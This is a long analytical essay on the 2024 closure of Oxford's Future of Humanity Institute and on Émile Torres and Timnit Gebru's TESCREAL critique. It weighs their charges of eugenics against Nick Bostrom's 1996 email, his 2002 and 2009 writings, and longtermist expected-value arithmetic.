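# Émile Torres, Timnit Gebru and allied critics on the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

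## The closure and what the critics said about it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including how the species might destroy itself. The university closed it on 16 April 2024. Several of the institute's long-standing critics welcomed the news. The most prominent was Émile Torres, an intellectual historian who had once shared the institute's outlook. In Andrew Anthony's *‘Eugenics on steroids’* (2024), a Guardian article published on 28 April, Torres called the institute's work a "noxious ideology" and supplied the phrase in the headline.

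Earlier that month, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had published a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks. They traced the race to seven overlapping ideologies, which they named the TESCREAL bundle, and traced the bundle to eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by controlling heredity. The paper and the closure were separate events, although FHI had contributed to at least two of the seven ideologies, effective altruism and longtermism.

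### What the institute was

Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) traces FHI's first money to James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Ough, a journalist, interviewed many of the staff and later expanded his article into a book chapter. His history is the fullest available, but it relies heavily on the institute's side of the story. The chair of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a stock statement.

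Bostrom recruited researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, he wanted to "shield them from ordinary academic pressures". Staff did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals.

In the early years, the institute's researchers worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom was a transhumanist, someone who believes people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. By the early 2010s the group had largely wound this work down and turned to catastrophic risks. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of machines far more capable than people, and *The Precipice* (2020), by his colleague Toby Ord, covered man-made pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

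The idea of existential risk connected much of this. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which includes cases where civilisation survives but can never recover or develop. Bostrom introduced the term and was writing about such risks before FHI existed.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Ord helped start it. In 2009 he met the philosopher William MacAskill, and they went on to found Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income to causes they judge effective. The movement first focused on poverty in the developing world, but many of its members later turned towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the overriding one.

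Critics use "longtermism" to mean more than its bare definition. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, describes it as the view that humanity stands at a crossroads between self-destruction and a glorious future, and that threats to the survival of civilisation should therefore come first. Torres goes further in *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* (2023), tying longtermism to a vision in which people re-engineer the species, colonise space and plunder the resources of the cosmos. Someone could accept the bare definition and reject this vision, and much of the dispute between Torres and the longtermists is over how far accepting the definition commits a person to the vision.

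People who objected to these ideas could fairly criticize FHI. In their closing statement, its staff listed existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism among the ideas the institute had helped to start.

### From the freeze to the closure

The institute's relations with the Faculty of Philosophy had been poor for some time, and several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. By then the institute was outgrowing the faculty. It employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers and drew more money and attention than the faculty did.

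From late 2020, FHI could no longer hire or raise funds, apart from occasional exceptions that it had to negotiate. In its statement, the institute attributed this freeze to the faculty. Staff whom Ough interviewed believed it was meant to throttle their work. The faculty has never publicly given its own account.

The effects were slow to appear but became severe. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. The letter reached the faculty, but Cotton-Barratt had not sent it to them. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level.

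Two scandals followed, the first about two years into the freeze. In the autumn of 2022 the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major backer of effective altruism, collapsed in fraud. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, with an apology, after learning that the email was about to be exposed. The university suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

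Throughout this period, senior staff considered handing the management to a chief executive while Bostrom continued to lead the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics, but none of these plans went ahead. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

Anthony wrote that the institute shut "without warning", which was true for the public, but inside FHI the decision about contracts was already months old. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to collect his computer. On 16 April, a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website.

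Oxford gave very little explanation. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell, for *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, that the university had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, which had made "an important contribution" to its field, and that it thanked the researchers. The university wrote to Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had made its decision after such a review. Neither statement explains why Oxford closed FHI rather than any other research centre. In an account Oxford has not contradicted, Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute, and had denied when he asked that the email played any part.

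The institute's own people blamed the faculty, writing of "increasing administrative headwinds". Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, wrote in his retrospective *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that bureaucracy had gradually suffocated the institute. He also conceded that FHI had put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with its hosts, and warned that his history would not be unbiased.

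Two days after the closure, the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that the reasons for the freeze were not public, and asked commenters not to speculate about them. Others, including the institute's critics, did speculate.

### Who Torres and Gebru are

Torres was once a longtermist and wrote an introduction to existential risk, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017). They also wrote *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of the science and ethics of the subject. The encyclopedia entry *Émile P. Torres* lists both books. By May 2023, when Current Affairs published the interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres had become one of the best-known public opponents of effective altruism and longtermism.

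Torres also found Bostrom's old email. They describe the discovery in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, the first essay in a series for the online magazine Truthdig on what Torres sees as the racist underpinnings of longtermism.

Gebru is a computer scientist who has studied the harms that existing AI systems do. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that the company forced her out after a long disagreement over a research paper on the risks of large language models, which are AI models trained on vast amounts of text. She then founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR). According to Fortune (2022), she wanted to press for change in the industry from outside it.

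### How the critics read the closure

Torres's comments on the closure appeared in Anthony's article. Torres denounced the institute's work as a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". Cherwell's report attributes both phrases to Torres, probably taking them from the Guardian, and adds that Torres pointed to the many scandals around effective altruism and longtermism. Torres does not appear to have written their own essay on the closure that April or May.

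Both phrases are judgments of the institute's ideas, and neither explains why Oxford closed the institute. The charge of eugenics also predated the closure. According to Ough, Torres and other critics had taken Bostrom's 1996 email, and the apology he published with it, as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. The only direct testimony on whether the email also led Oxford to close the institute is Bostrom's statement that he was told it did not.

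Torres had also described effective altruism as a movement in decline some months before the institute closed, and the closure fitted that account. They opened *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies*, which Truthdig published on 9 November 2023, by writing that the movement had just had a "no good, very bad year", a year after it had been "flying high".

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against human genetic enhancement, was blunter. *End of the Future of Humanity*, posted on its blog Biopolitical Times the week after the closure, called the end of the institute "good news for the future of humanity". The group had been criticising Bostrom since at least 2006. The post described effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as interlocking and pernicious ideologies that FHI had come to promote. This chronology is somewhat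 off, since by Ough's account the institute began with enhancement and its staff had mostly dropped the subject before the word longtermism was in use.

To explain Oxford's decision, the Center also wrote that it was not "much of a stretch" to think Bankman-Fried's disgrace had affected the university's attitude. The post gives no evidence for this beyond the timing, and it reduces effective altruism to "earn to give", the practice of choosing a lucrative career in order to donate the proceeds, which is only one part of the movement. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, said the fraud and the email may both have contributed, and guessed that effective altruism "probably wasn't welcome" among Oxford's philosophers. Neither source knew why Oxford had acted, but BioEdge made clear that it was speculating.

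Some detractors joked that the one thing the institute had failed to foresee was its own demise. The joke was unfair. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, the chapter that grew out of his article, that FHI staff held a brainstorming session in 2019 on threats to the institute's existence. They collected ideas in a shared document and voted on them, and many people proposed some version of trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze.

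Gebru has made no known public statement on the closure. DAIR presents her joint paper with Torres on its website, under the title *The TESCREAL Bundle*, without mentioning the closure. The paper appeared in the issue of First Monday dated 1 April 2024, fifteen days before the university closed the institute, and is about where the ambition to build AGI came from. Only Torres is known to have commented on the closure, and the joint paper is not grounds for attributing those comments to Gebru.

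## The argument of the TESCREAL paper

In their First Monday paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build AGI. They thought profit was an obvious motive but left much unexplained, so they looked for the ideas behind the effort. According to Anuja Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they drew on the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on its projects and finances, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres argue in their abstract that the movement to build AGI has its roots in eugenics, and that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class, sex and disability therefore remain widespread in it.

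Torres proposed the acronym as a single word to replace the lists of movements in the paper's draft. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation between Torres and Gebru, Torres recalled that the draft had become unmanageable because each person they discussed, such as Bostrom, belonged to several overlapping movements, and they had to list them all every time. Gebru, who had wanted to write about eugenics and AGI, remembered having to remind readers of Bostrom's affiliations before she could make any point.

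### The seven ideologies

The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, roughly in the order in which the movements appeared. Transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism all had a home at FHI. Torres's article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) and an online digest of the paper by Globaia describe the other four along these lines:

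- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, libertarian in outlook, which Max More and others started in the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism: AI that improves itself will set off an "intelligence explosion", after which change will outrun human understanding.
- Cosmism, in the modern form of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel: humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
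- Rationalism: a community that tries to train bias out of human reasoning, and that grew up around LessWrong, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it.

### The premises

The argument has six premises.

1. Transhumanism grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and the other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or close to it.
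2. The same people and institutions recur across the seven movements.
3. The movements share a belief that advanced technology will bring either utopia or apocalypse.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists persist in these communities.
5. Adherents of the bundle, and the donors who support it, drive the race to build AGI.
6. Nobody can test a system for safety if its builders have not defined what it is for.

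Premises 1 to 4 support treating seven ideologies as one bundle. Premise 6 is enough to support the paper's practical conclusion that researchers should give up on AGI and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Engineers who had never heard of transhumanism would have just as much trouble testing a machine meant to do everything. A reader can therefore accept the engineering advice without accepting the history. Someone who accepts the history may also still think that general systems are worth building.

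Premises 2, 3 and 6 hold in some form despite the objections to them. Premise 1 holds for about half of the bundle. Premises 4 and 5 may be true, but the two critics mostly offer quotations and biographies, which are the wrong kind of evidence to settle either premise.

### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves by method. The first wave began with Francis Galton's work after Darwin and, by their dating, declined in the 1970s. Its adherents tried to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. "Positive" eugenics meant more children from people with favoured traits, and "negative" eugenics meant stopping the supposedly unfit from passing on their genes. Second-wave eugenicists want to use technology to alter individuals within a single generation. Jaiswal's summary dates the start of this wave to the 1990s, though Torres told the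 Truthdig audience that it was a response to the genetic engineering of the 1970s. Torres says transhumanism began when some first-wave eugenicists asked why they should stop at the best possible human being instead of aiming for a superior successor. It later adopted the second wave's methods.

The best-documented link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia says he developed transhumanism while he was president, a minor error in the order of events. *Robert Millikan, Japanese Internment, and Eugenics* (2023), a history unconnected to the TESCREAL dispute, includes Huxley among the scientists who continued to argue for eugenics into the 1960s.

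Torres also says that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics called "liberal eugenics", in which individuals rather than the state choose the improvements. Even if that classification is correct, whether it counts against transhumanism depends on what made the first wave of eugenics wrong. If the wrong was coercion, a voluntary programme avoids it, unless Torres is right that a liberal programme would become illiberal in practice. If it was ranking people by their supposed hereditary worth, a voluntary programme could well repeat it.

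Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are plainly varieties of transhumanism, and Yudkowsky was an Extropian before he founded LessWrong. The link to effective altruism is weaker. Torres describes it as what happens when Rationalists turn to ethics, but Ord and MacAskill met in 2009, the same year LessWrong began, and their first cause was poverty. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru conceded that the movements in the second half of the acronym do not have to be transhumanist, and suggested that all seven shared a utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been very influential, but added that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. That leaves no single doctrine that every member of the bundle must hold. The seven have a family resemblance, which is a good reason to study them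 together but does not justify attributing the beliefs of one to another.

Even if the whole genealogy were right, it would not settle whether the doctrines are true, because people can find good reasons for a view that its first advocates held for bad ones. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes a related point about research communities, which can have objectionable origins and still develop in valuable directions. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. If a position could be refuted by its origins, the critics' position would be refuted too.

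Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes are still present. If so, the history matters because it explains a current fault. This makes premise 4 much more important to their case than ancestry.

### Bostrom and the question of membership

Bostrom fits the acronym better than almost anyone. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism. Torres adds that Bostrom anticipates the singularity, has very close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and is a close colleague of Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist.

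These links vary in strength. Bostrom built or joined the transhumanist, Extropian and longtermist movements himself, but Torres connects him to cosmism only through his acquaintance with a cosmist. Globaia's digest, which follows the paper's own table of affiliations, lists him under four of the seven ideologies (transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism).

The same digest lists FHI under transhumanism, which fits the institute's early work, and longtermism, which fits its later years. Elsewhere, Torres calls it a leading TESCREAL organisation and notes that for many years it shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation.

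The overlap is real, at least among the leaders. How far it extends depends on who counts as a member, and Torres defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same Truthdig article. The term first means someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle", and some paragraphs later "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". Bostrom meets both definitions. A person who gives to malaria charities on an effective altruist's advice and reads LessWrong also meets the second, looser one.

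In practice, Gebru has applied the label even more broadly. In a post quoted by People of Color in Tech (2023), she wrote that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her grounds were that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. By that standard, it would be hard to discuss the risk without being counted as part of the bundle.

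### Shared hopes, and whether they conflict

The people in the bundle disagree fiercely about AI. Yudkowsky expects that AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, thinks building it is a moral obligation. Gebru and Torres argue that the two camps differ mainly over the probability of disaster. Both imagine a future of digital minds, enhanced intelligence and settlement in space, and both think AGI will determine whether humanity gets there. The paper therefore describes the utopia and the apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin".

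In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts a good part of this. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agreed on, and that outsiders to Silicon Valley are in a similar position. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can have their argument only because both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future.

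Brennan argues that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, go further in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", arguing that the ideologies have conflicting tenets, so nobody could consistently accept them all. They continued to criticize the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they also argued for a futurism of the left.

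Gebru and Torres can reply that their claim concerns influence. Jaiswal reports that the paper acknowledges that many people working on AGI do not hold these views and may not notice how close they are to them. The reply also answers Hughes and Sennesh, because movements with incompatible programmes can share a picture of the future, as rival Marxist parties did. It does not excuse Torres's habit, in the journalism, of moving from claims about the bundle to claims about what "TESCREALists" believe.

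Brennan's other objection concerns thought experiments. Torres cites Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than causing barely noticeable eye discomfort to an unimaginably large number of people, and treats this as typical of an alienated way of thinking. Brennan replies that moral philosophers regularly use repugnant cases to find where people's principles and intuitions conflict, and that few of them act on the results. Yudkowsky's scenario could not be carried out anyway. When an argument would justify killing people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, philosophers in these movements usually treat it as a paradox to solve.

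This is a fair account of how philosophers argue, but Brennan concedes that effective altruists and Rationalists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions outside the classroom. When they stop following an argument because it has become monstrous, they call it "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled place to do so. Their restraint comes more from ordinary good sense than from the theory. Torres has not shown that many people have followed these arguments all the way, but is entitled to ask what would stop them.

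### Discriminatory attitudes

To support premise 4, Gebru and Torres quote leading figures, including Bostrom in his 1996 email, and point to approving citations of Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. They also object to the communities' preoccupation with IQ, which they trace to the first-wave eugenicists. Their most telling example involves an institution and not just an individual's remarks. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on members of the community. It deducted points for an IQ below 120 and rated people who worked on poverty or climate change below those who worked on AI.

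Several people and at least one organisation therefore did what the critics say, but this does not show that such attitudes are "pervasive", as the paper calls them. Torres told Truthdig readers that the first article in the series had catalogued some of the more "egregious and shocking" cases, and the worst cases cannot show how common the attitudes are. They also cannot show that the attitudes come from eugenics by way of transhumanism, since many universities and employers also prize test scores. A survey of attitudes in these movements, with a comparison group from similar professions, would test the premise better than more quotations.

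### Who drives the race to AGI

The case for premise 5 is strongest in the early history of AGI. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", co-wrote the first book on the subject and wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI". Jaan Tallinn, a founder of two organisations concerned with existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind, whose stated goal was AGI. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel also backed DeepMind and later helped start OpenAI. According to Gebru, deep learning researchers, who had mostly been outside the bundle, then joined forces with companies whose founders were in it.

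*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of how experts predict technological change, offers independent support. It examines "transformationalists", experts who publicly disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it will be a blessing, but who are all convinced that it is coming and is urgent. The study takes the singularitarian movement as the natural starting point for this outlook. Singularitarianism is one of the seven ideologies in the TESCREAL acronym, and its connection to this outlook can be traced without going through eugenics.

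However, the ideologies could have started the race without being what drives it now. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive" but calls the ideologies an equally integral part of the picture. The evidence does not show how much each contributes. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements, and Bristow and colleagues observe that the critics themselves acknowledge uncertainty about how far developers endorse the ideas. A test of the ideologies' current influence would be whether large firms would spend less on general systems if the believers left. Records of why boards and investors approved particular projects might answer that, but a list of the founders' friends and donors cannot.

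### Systems without a scope

The paper's engineering argument is about testing. To test a product, engineers need to know what it is supposed to do, who will use it and under what conditions, so that they can decide which failures matter and look for them. The builders of AGI promise a system that can perform any task, so engineers lack this information. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test which uses such a system is fit for, and that today's models, which companies advertise as steps towards AGI, already have this problem.

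Gebru and Torres link the pursuit of AGI to further harms. A model meant for every task needs so much training text that its makers are less likely to document or understand the data. Building the model takes a great deal of energy, and the resulting environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. They also argue that a company that describes its work as protecting humanity from a future AGI can call itself a safety organisation while selling an unsafe product.

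Developers do test general models for particular dangers they choose. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, describe the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, most of which set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive hacking and for loss of control over the system. A hospital could likewise test a general model for one defined use. So the premise is too strong if it means that no useful test is possible. But passing tests for a few chosen dangers does not show that a product is safe for every use its maker invites, and according to Silva and Oduro most of these frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination. The narrower claim that nobody can certify a system for unlimited purposes holds even if AGI is possible, since a more capable system has more uses to check.

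Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, reach a similar position with a different argument. The sixteen researchers describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, none of which depends on a view about eugenics. One is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and face more work later. They count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system performs to the variety of data it accepts, and cite a finding that most papers never define the word even when their argument depends on it. They want AI research to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI.

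### How scholars have used the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make modest use of Gebru and Torres, citing them among the researchers who question the motives and incentives behind AGI. Other work from 2025 overlaps with the TESCREAL paper's themes but groups the ideas differently. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives talk, describes a broader belief that technological solutions are superior to all others. Transhumanism counts there as one expression of the doctrine, while longtermism can either present AGI as necessary for humanity's future or supply reasons to fear it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is closer to Gebru and Torres. It treats AGI as a "longtermist vehicle" and argues that stories of salvation and apocalypse together make the technology seem urgent and unavoidable. It also shows the risk of grouping different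 thinkers together, because it lists Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the singularity, with Yudkowsky among those who warn of disaster.

Silva and Oduro, writing in 2026, rely more heavily on the paper. They apply its genealogy to the AI safety movement, whereas Gebru and Torres wrote about the race to build AGI. They argue that the field's neglect of anti-Black racism stems from its intellectual roots. They then use language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

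The figures are striking, but they partly result from the method. The models assigned each paper one main subject, using only its title and abstract. The definition of "ethics" covered discrimination, while the definition of "safety" covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racial harm would nearly always be classified as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions are their main design decision, and they chose this definition of safety because institutions use it. Their finding that 55% of race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of the total, is less affected by this problem and is good evidence that the two fields work separately. Silva and Oduro base their claim that eugenics explains the separation on Gebru and Torres's history, which a count of papers cannot test.

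## The charges against Bostrom, longtermism and the donors

Torres bases the charge of eugenics mainly on Bostrom's writing, especially the 1996 email and a short passage in a 2002 paper. The objection to longtermism as a way of reasoning is separate and does not depend on the email. Critics also object to the sources of the institute's funding.

### The email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics who sometimes posted to the Extropians' mailing list. Ough recounts that in a thread about offensive styles of communication, Bostrom wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that a repugnant formulation appealed to him all the more if it was correct. His example was the assertion that black people are less intelligent than white people, a sentence he said he liked and thought true. He explained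 that he meant average IQ, acknowledged that he might have the facts wrong, and denied that he disliked black people or thought it fair to treat them badly. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as an outburst of hatred, and he spelled out that imagined outburst, including a racial slur. He concluded that such bluntness might not work well with outsiders.

Torres found the message in 2022 and, according to their account in Truthdig, wrote to everyone in the thread to check that it was genuine. Torres also asked Sandberg, who apparently alerted Bostrom.

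In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said it did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". He called the slur repulsive and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending the email. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He declined to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying this was not his area of expertise. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but he favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and selection, including for some kinds of enhancement.

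Torres thinks a good apology should show that the person understands the wrong, feels remorse and is taking steps to put things right. They found almost none of this in Bostrom's. The charities he listed, including the Black Health Alliance, were ones he had already supported. Worse, in Torres's view, he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Gebru thought the apology and Sandberg's public defence of Bostrom were worse than the email, because the two men had prepared them for publication. One former member of FHI told Ough that the apology was "insensitive".

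The critics are right on their main point. Bostrom rejected the email as a whole, but his apology does not make clear whether he now thinks the claim is false. It is also hard to see how the email misrepresented his views "then", since he had written that he thought the sentence was true. But Torres goes too far in writing that Bostrom had expressed "exactly" Charles Murray's view that the difference is genetic. In the passage Torres quotes, Bostrom wrote about average scores and did not mention genes. Torres infers from Bostrom's silence in 2023 that he still believes white people are more intelligent. He may, but he might also have kept quiet because anything he said on the subject would have made matters worse.

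Oxford barred Bostrom from contacting his colleagues while it investigated him. On 10 August 2023, it concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The university had seven months and direct access to him, so its opinion of his sincerity deserves more weight than a stranger's. However, Bostrom has published only an excerpt from the university's letter. The excerpt contains no evidence and little reasoning, and it doesn't address whether longtermism is a form of eugenics.

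### The "dysgenic pressures" passage

Torres says a single statement should not define a person's life, and treats the email as background to Bostrom's later writing. The main evidence is his remark about "dysgenic pressures". Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, a news report from January 2023, also mentioned that critics had called this concern eugenicist. "Dysgenic" is the opposite of "eugenic", and worries about dysgenic trends motivated forced sterilisation and immigration restrictions in the twentieth century.

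Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted possible disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into posthumans. In a "shriek", a posthuman future realises very little of what was possible, and in a "whimper", it slowly loses what people value. Bostrom listed dysgenic pressure third among five crunches. He wrote that an advanced society might depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children. If that went on long enough, he wrote, the species might become more fertile and less clever.

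Torres quotes this part of the passage but leaves out what comes next, where Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt the danger:

- IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, although it was not yet clear whether the rise reflected real gains in important abilities.
- Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence, health and long life.
- Human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first.

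Bostrom ended the section by saying that a crunch was much less likely than a bang, and he advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. But he put each list in rough order of probability, and he ranked dysgenic pressure above the chance that the technology would prove too difficult. The paper came out while he was at Yale, three years before FHI was founded.

The passage is therefore poor evidence that fear of dysgenic trends drives longtermism. It better supports the milder charge that Bostrom welcomed what Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics, since his second reason for reassurance was that parents would be able to engineer cleverer children.

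Torres also sees a racial meaning in the passage, because white people tended to have fewer children than other groups at the time. Bostrom did not mention race. Torres has stronger evidence in a 2017 book chapter, where Bostrom and Sandberg repeated that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of the papers compared the test scores of black and white people, and argued that earlier studies had missed the correlation partly because they left out non-white people. Citing a paper for one correlation does not mean endorsing the rest of it, but Bostrom knew what he had written in 1996 and had good reason to choose his sources more carefully.

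Whether all this amounts to a continuing eugenic outlook depends on how broadly "eugenic" is defined. Bostrom has long thought that intelligence is partly heritable and worth raising by technology. Torres cites a 2014 paper in which Bostrom argued that ten rounds of embryo selection could raise IQ by as much as 130 points. Some bioethicists would call this eugenics in a broad sense, as Bostrom acknowledged in his apology. Torres's evidence connecting him with first-wave eugenics is the email, Bostrom's failure to withdraw its factual claim, and the 2017 citation. Bostrom's published rejections of racism and coercion, which Torres quotes but does not believe, count against that connection. It is reasonable to suspect that Bostrom privately kept some of his opinion about race and intelligence, but there is very little evidence that this opinion shaped his theory of existential risk.

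### Longtermist arithmetic

In an interview with Menhard, in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Torres gives Bostrom's estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future, most of them digital people in computer simulations spread across the universe. Suppose some project would lower the chance of extinction by 10^-20, or one part in a hundred billion billion. Its expected benefit is the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability:

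10^58 × 10^-20 = 10^38 lives

Saving a billion people alive today, with certainty, counts as only 10^9 lives, so by this measure the project is better by a factor of 10^29. Bostrom himself, not his critics, introduced probabilities this small, using a reduction of the same size in a 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority.

The calculation depends on the assumptions that a possible future life counts as much as an actual one, that adding a happy person to the world makes it better, and that probabilities, however small, multiply in the ordinary way. Basing a decision on the result also requires believing that people should do whatever has the highest expected value.

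The result also depends heavily on the assumed size of the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would live if humanity lasted ten million years at a steady population. With Sagan's figure, the same project is worth 0.000005 of a life, and it would have to cut the risk by two in a million to match saving a billion people. The extreme result therefore comes from counting digital people, and Torres points out that consciousness may be possible only in biological tissue. But ordinary doubt about the larger figure is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because even a one-in-a-billion chance that it is right leaves 10^29 expected lives.

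Torres fears that longtermists will treat any disaster short of extinction as trivial. Torres also fears that a true believer who sees utopia within reach might kill "maybe a million" people who stood in the way, as followers of earlier utopian movements did.

Two of Bostrom's remarks seem to support this fear. In 2002 he wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he described a collapse of civilisation that survivors could rebuild from as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He was distinguishing disasters that allow a recovery from those that do not, and in the next sentence he suggested that perhaps we should view both kinds as "unimaginably bad outcomes" in our moral and practical attitudes. He had also cautioned in 2002 that calling a risk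 endurable did not make it acceptable.

In context, the massacre line is a tasteless joke about a real distinction, and Bostrom is not recommending anything with it. The "ripples" remark is harder to excuse. Bostrom added that these catastrophes, including two world wars, had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. That is plausible only if the total is so large that tens of millions of deaths barely change it, and Torres objects to looking at suffering this way.

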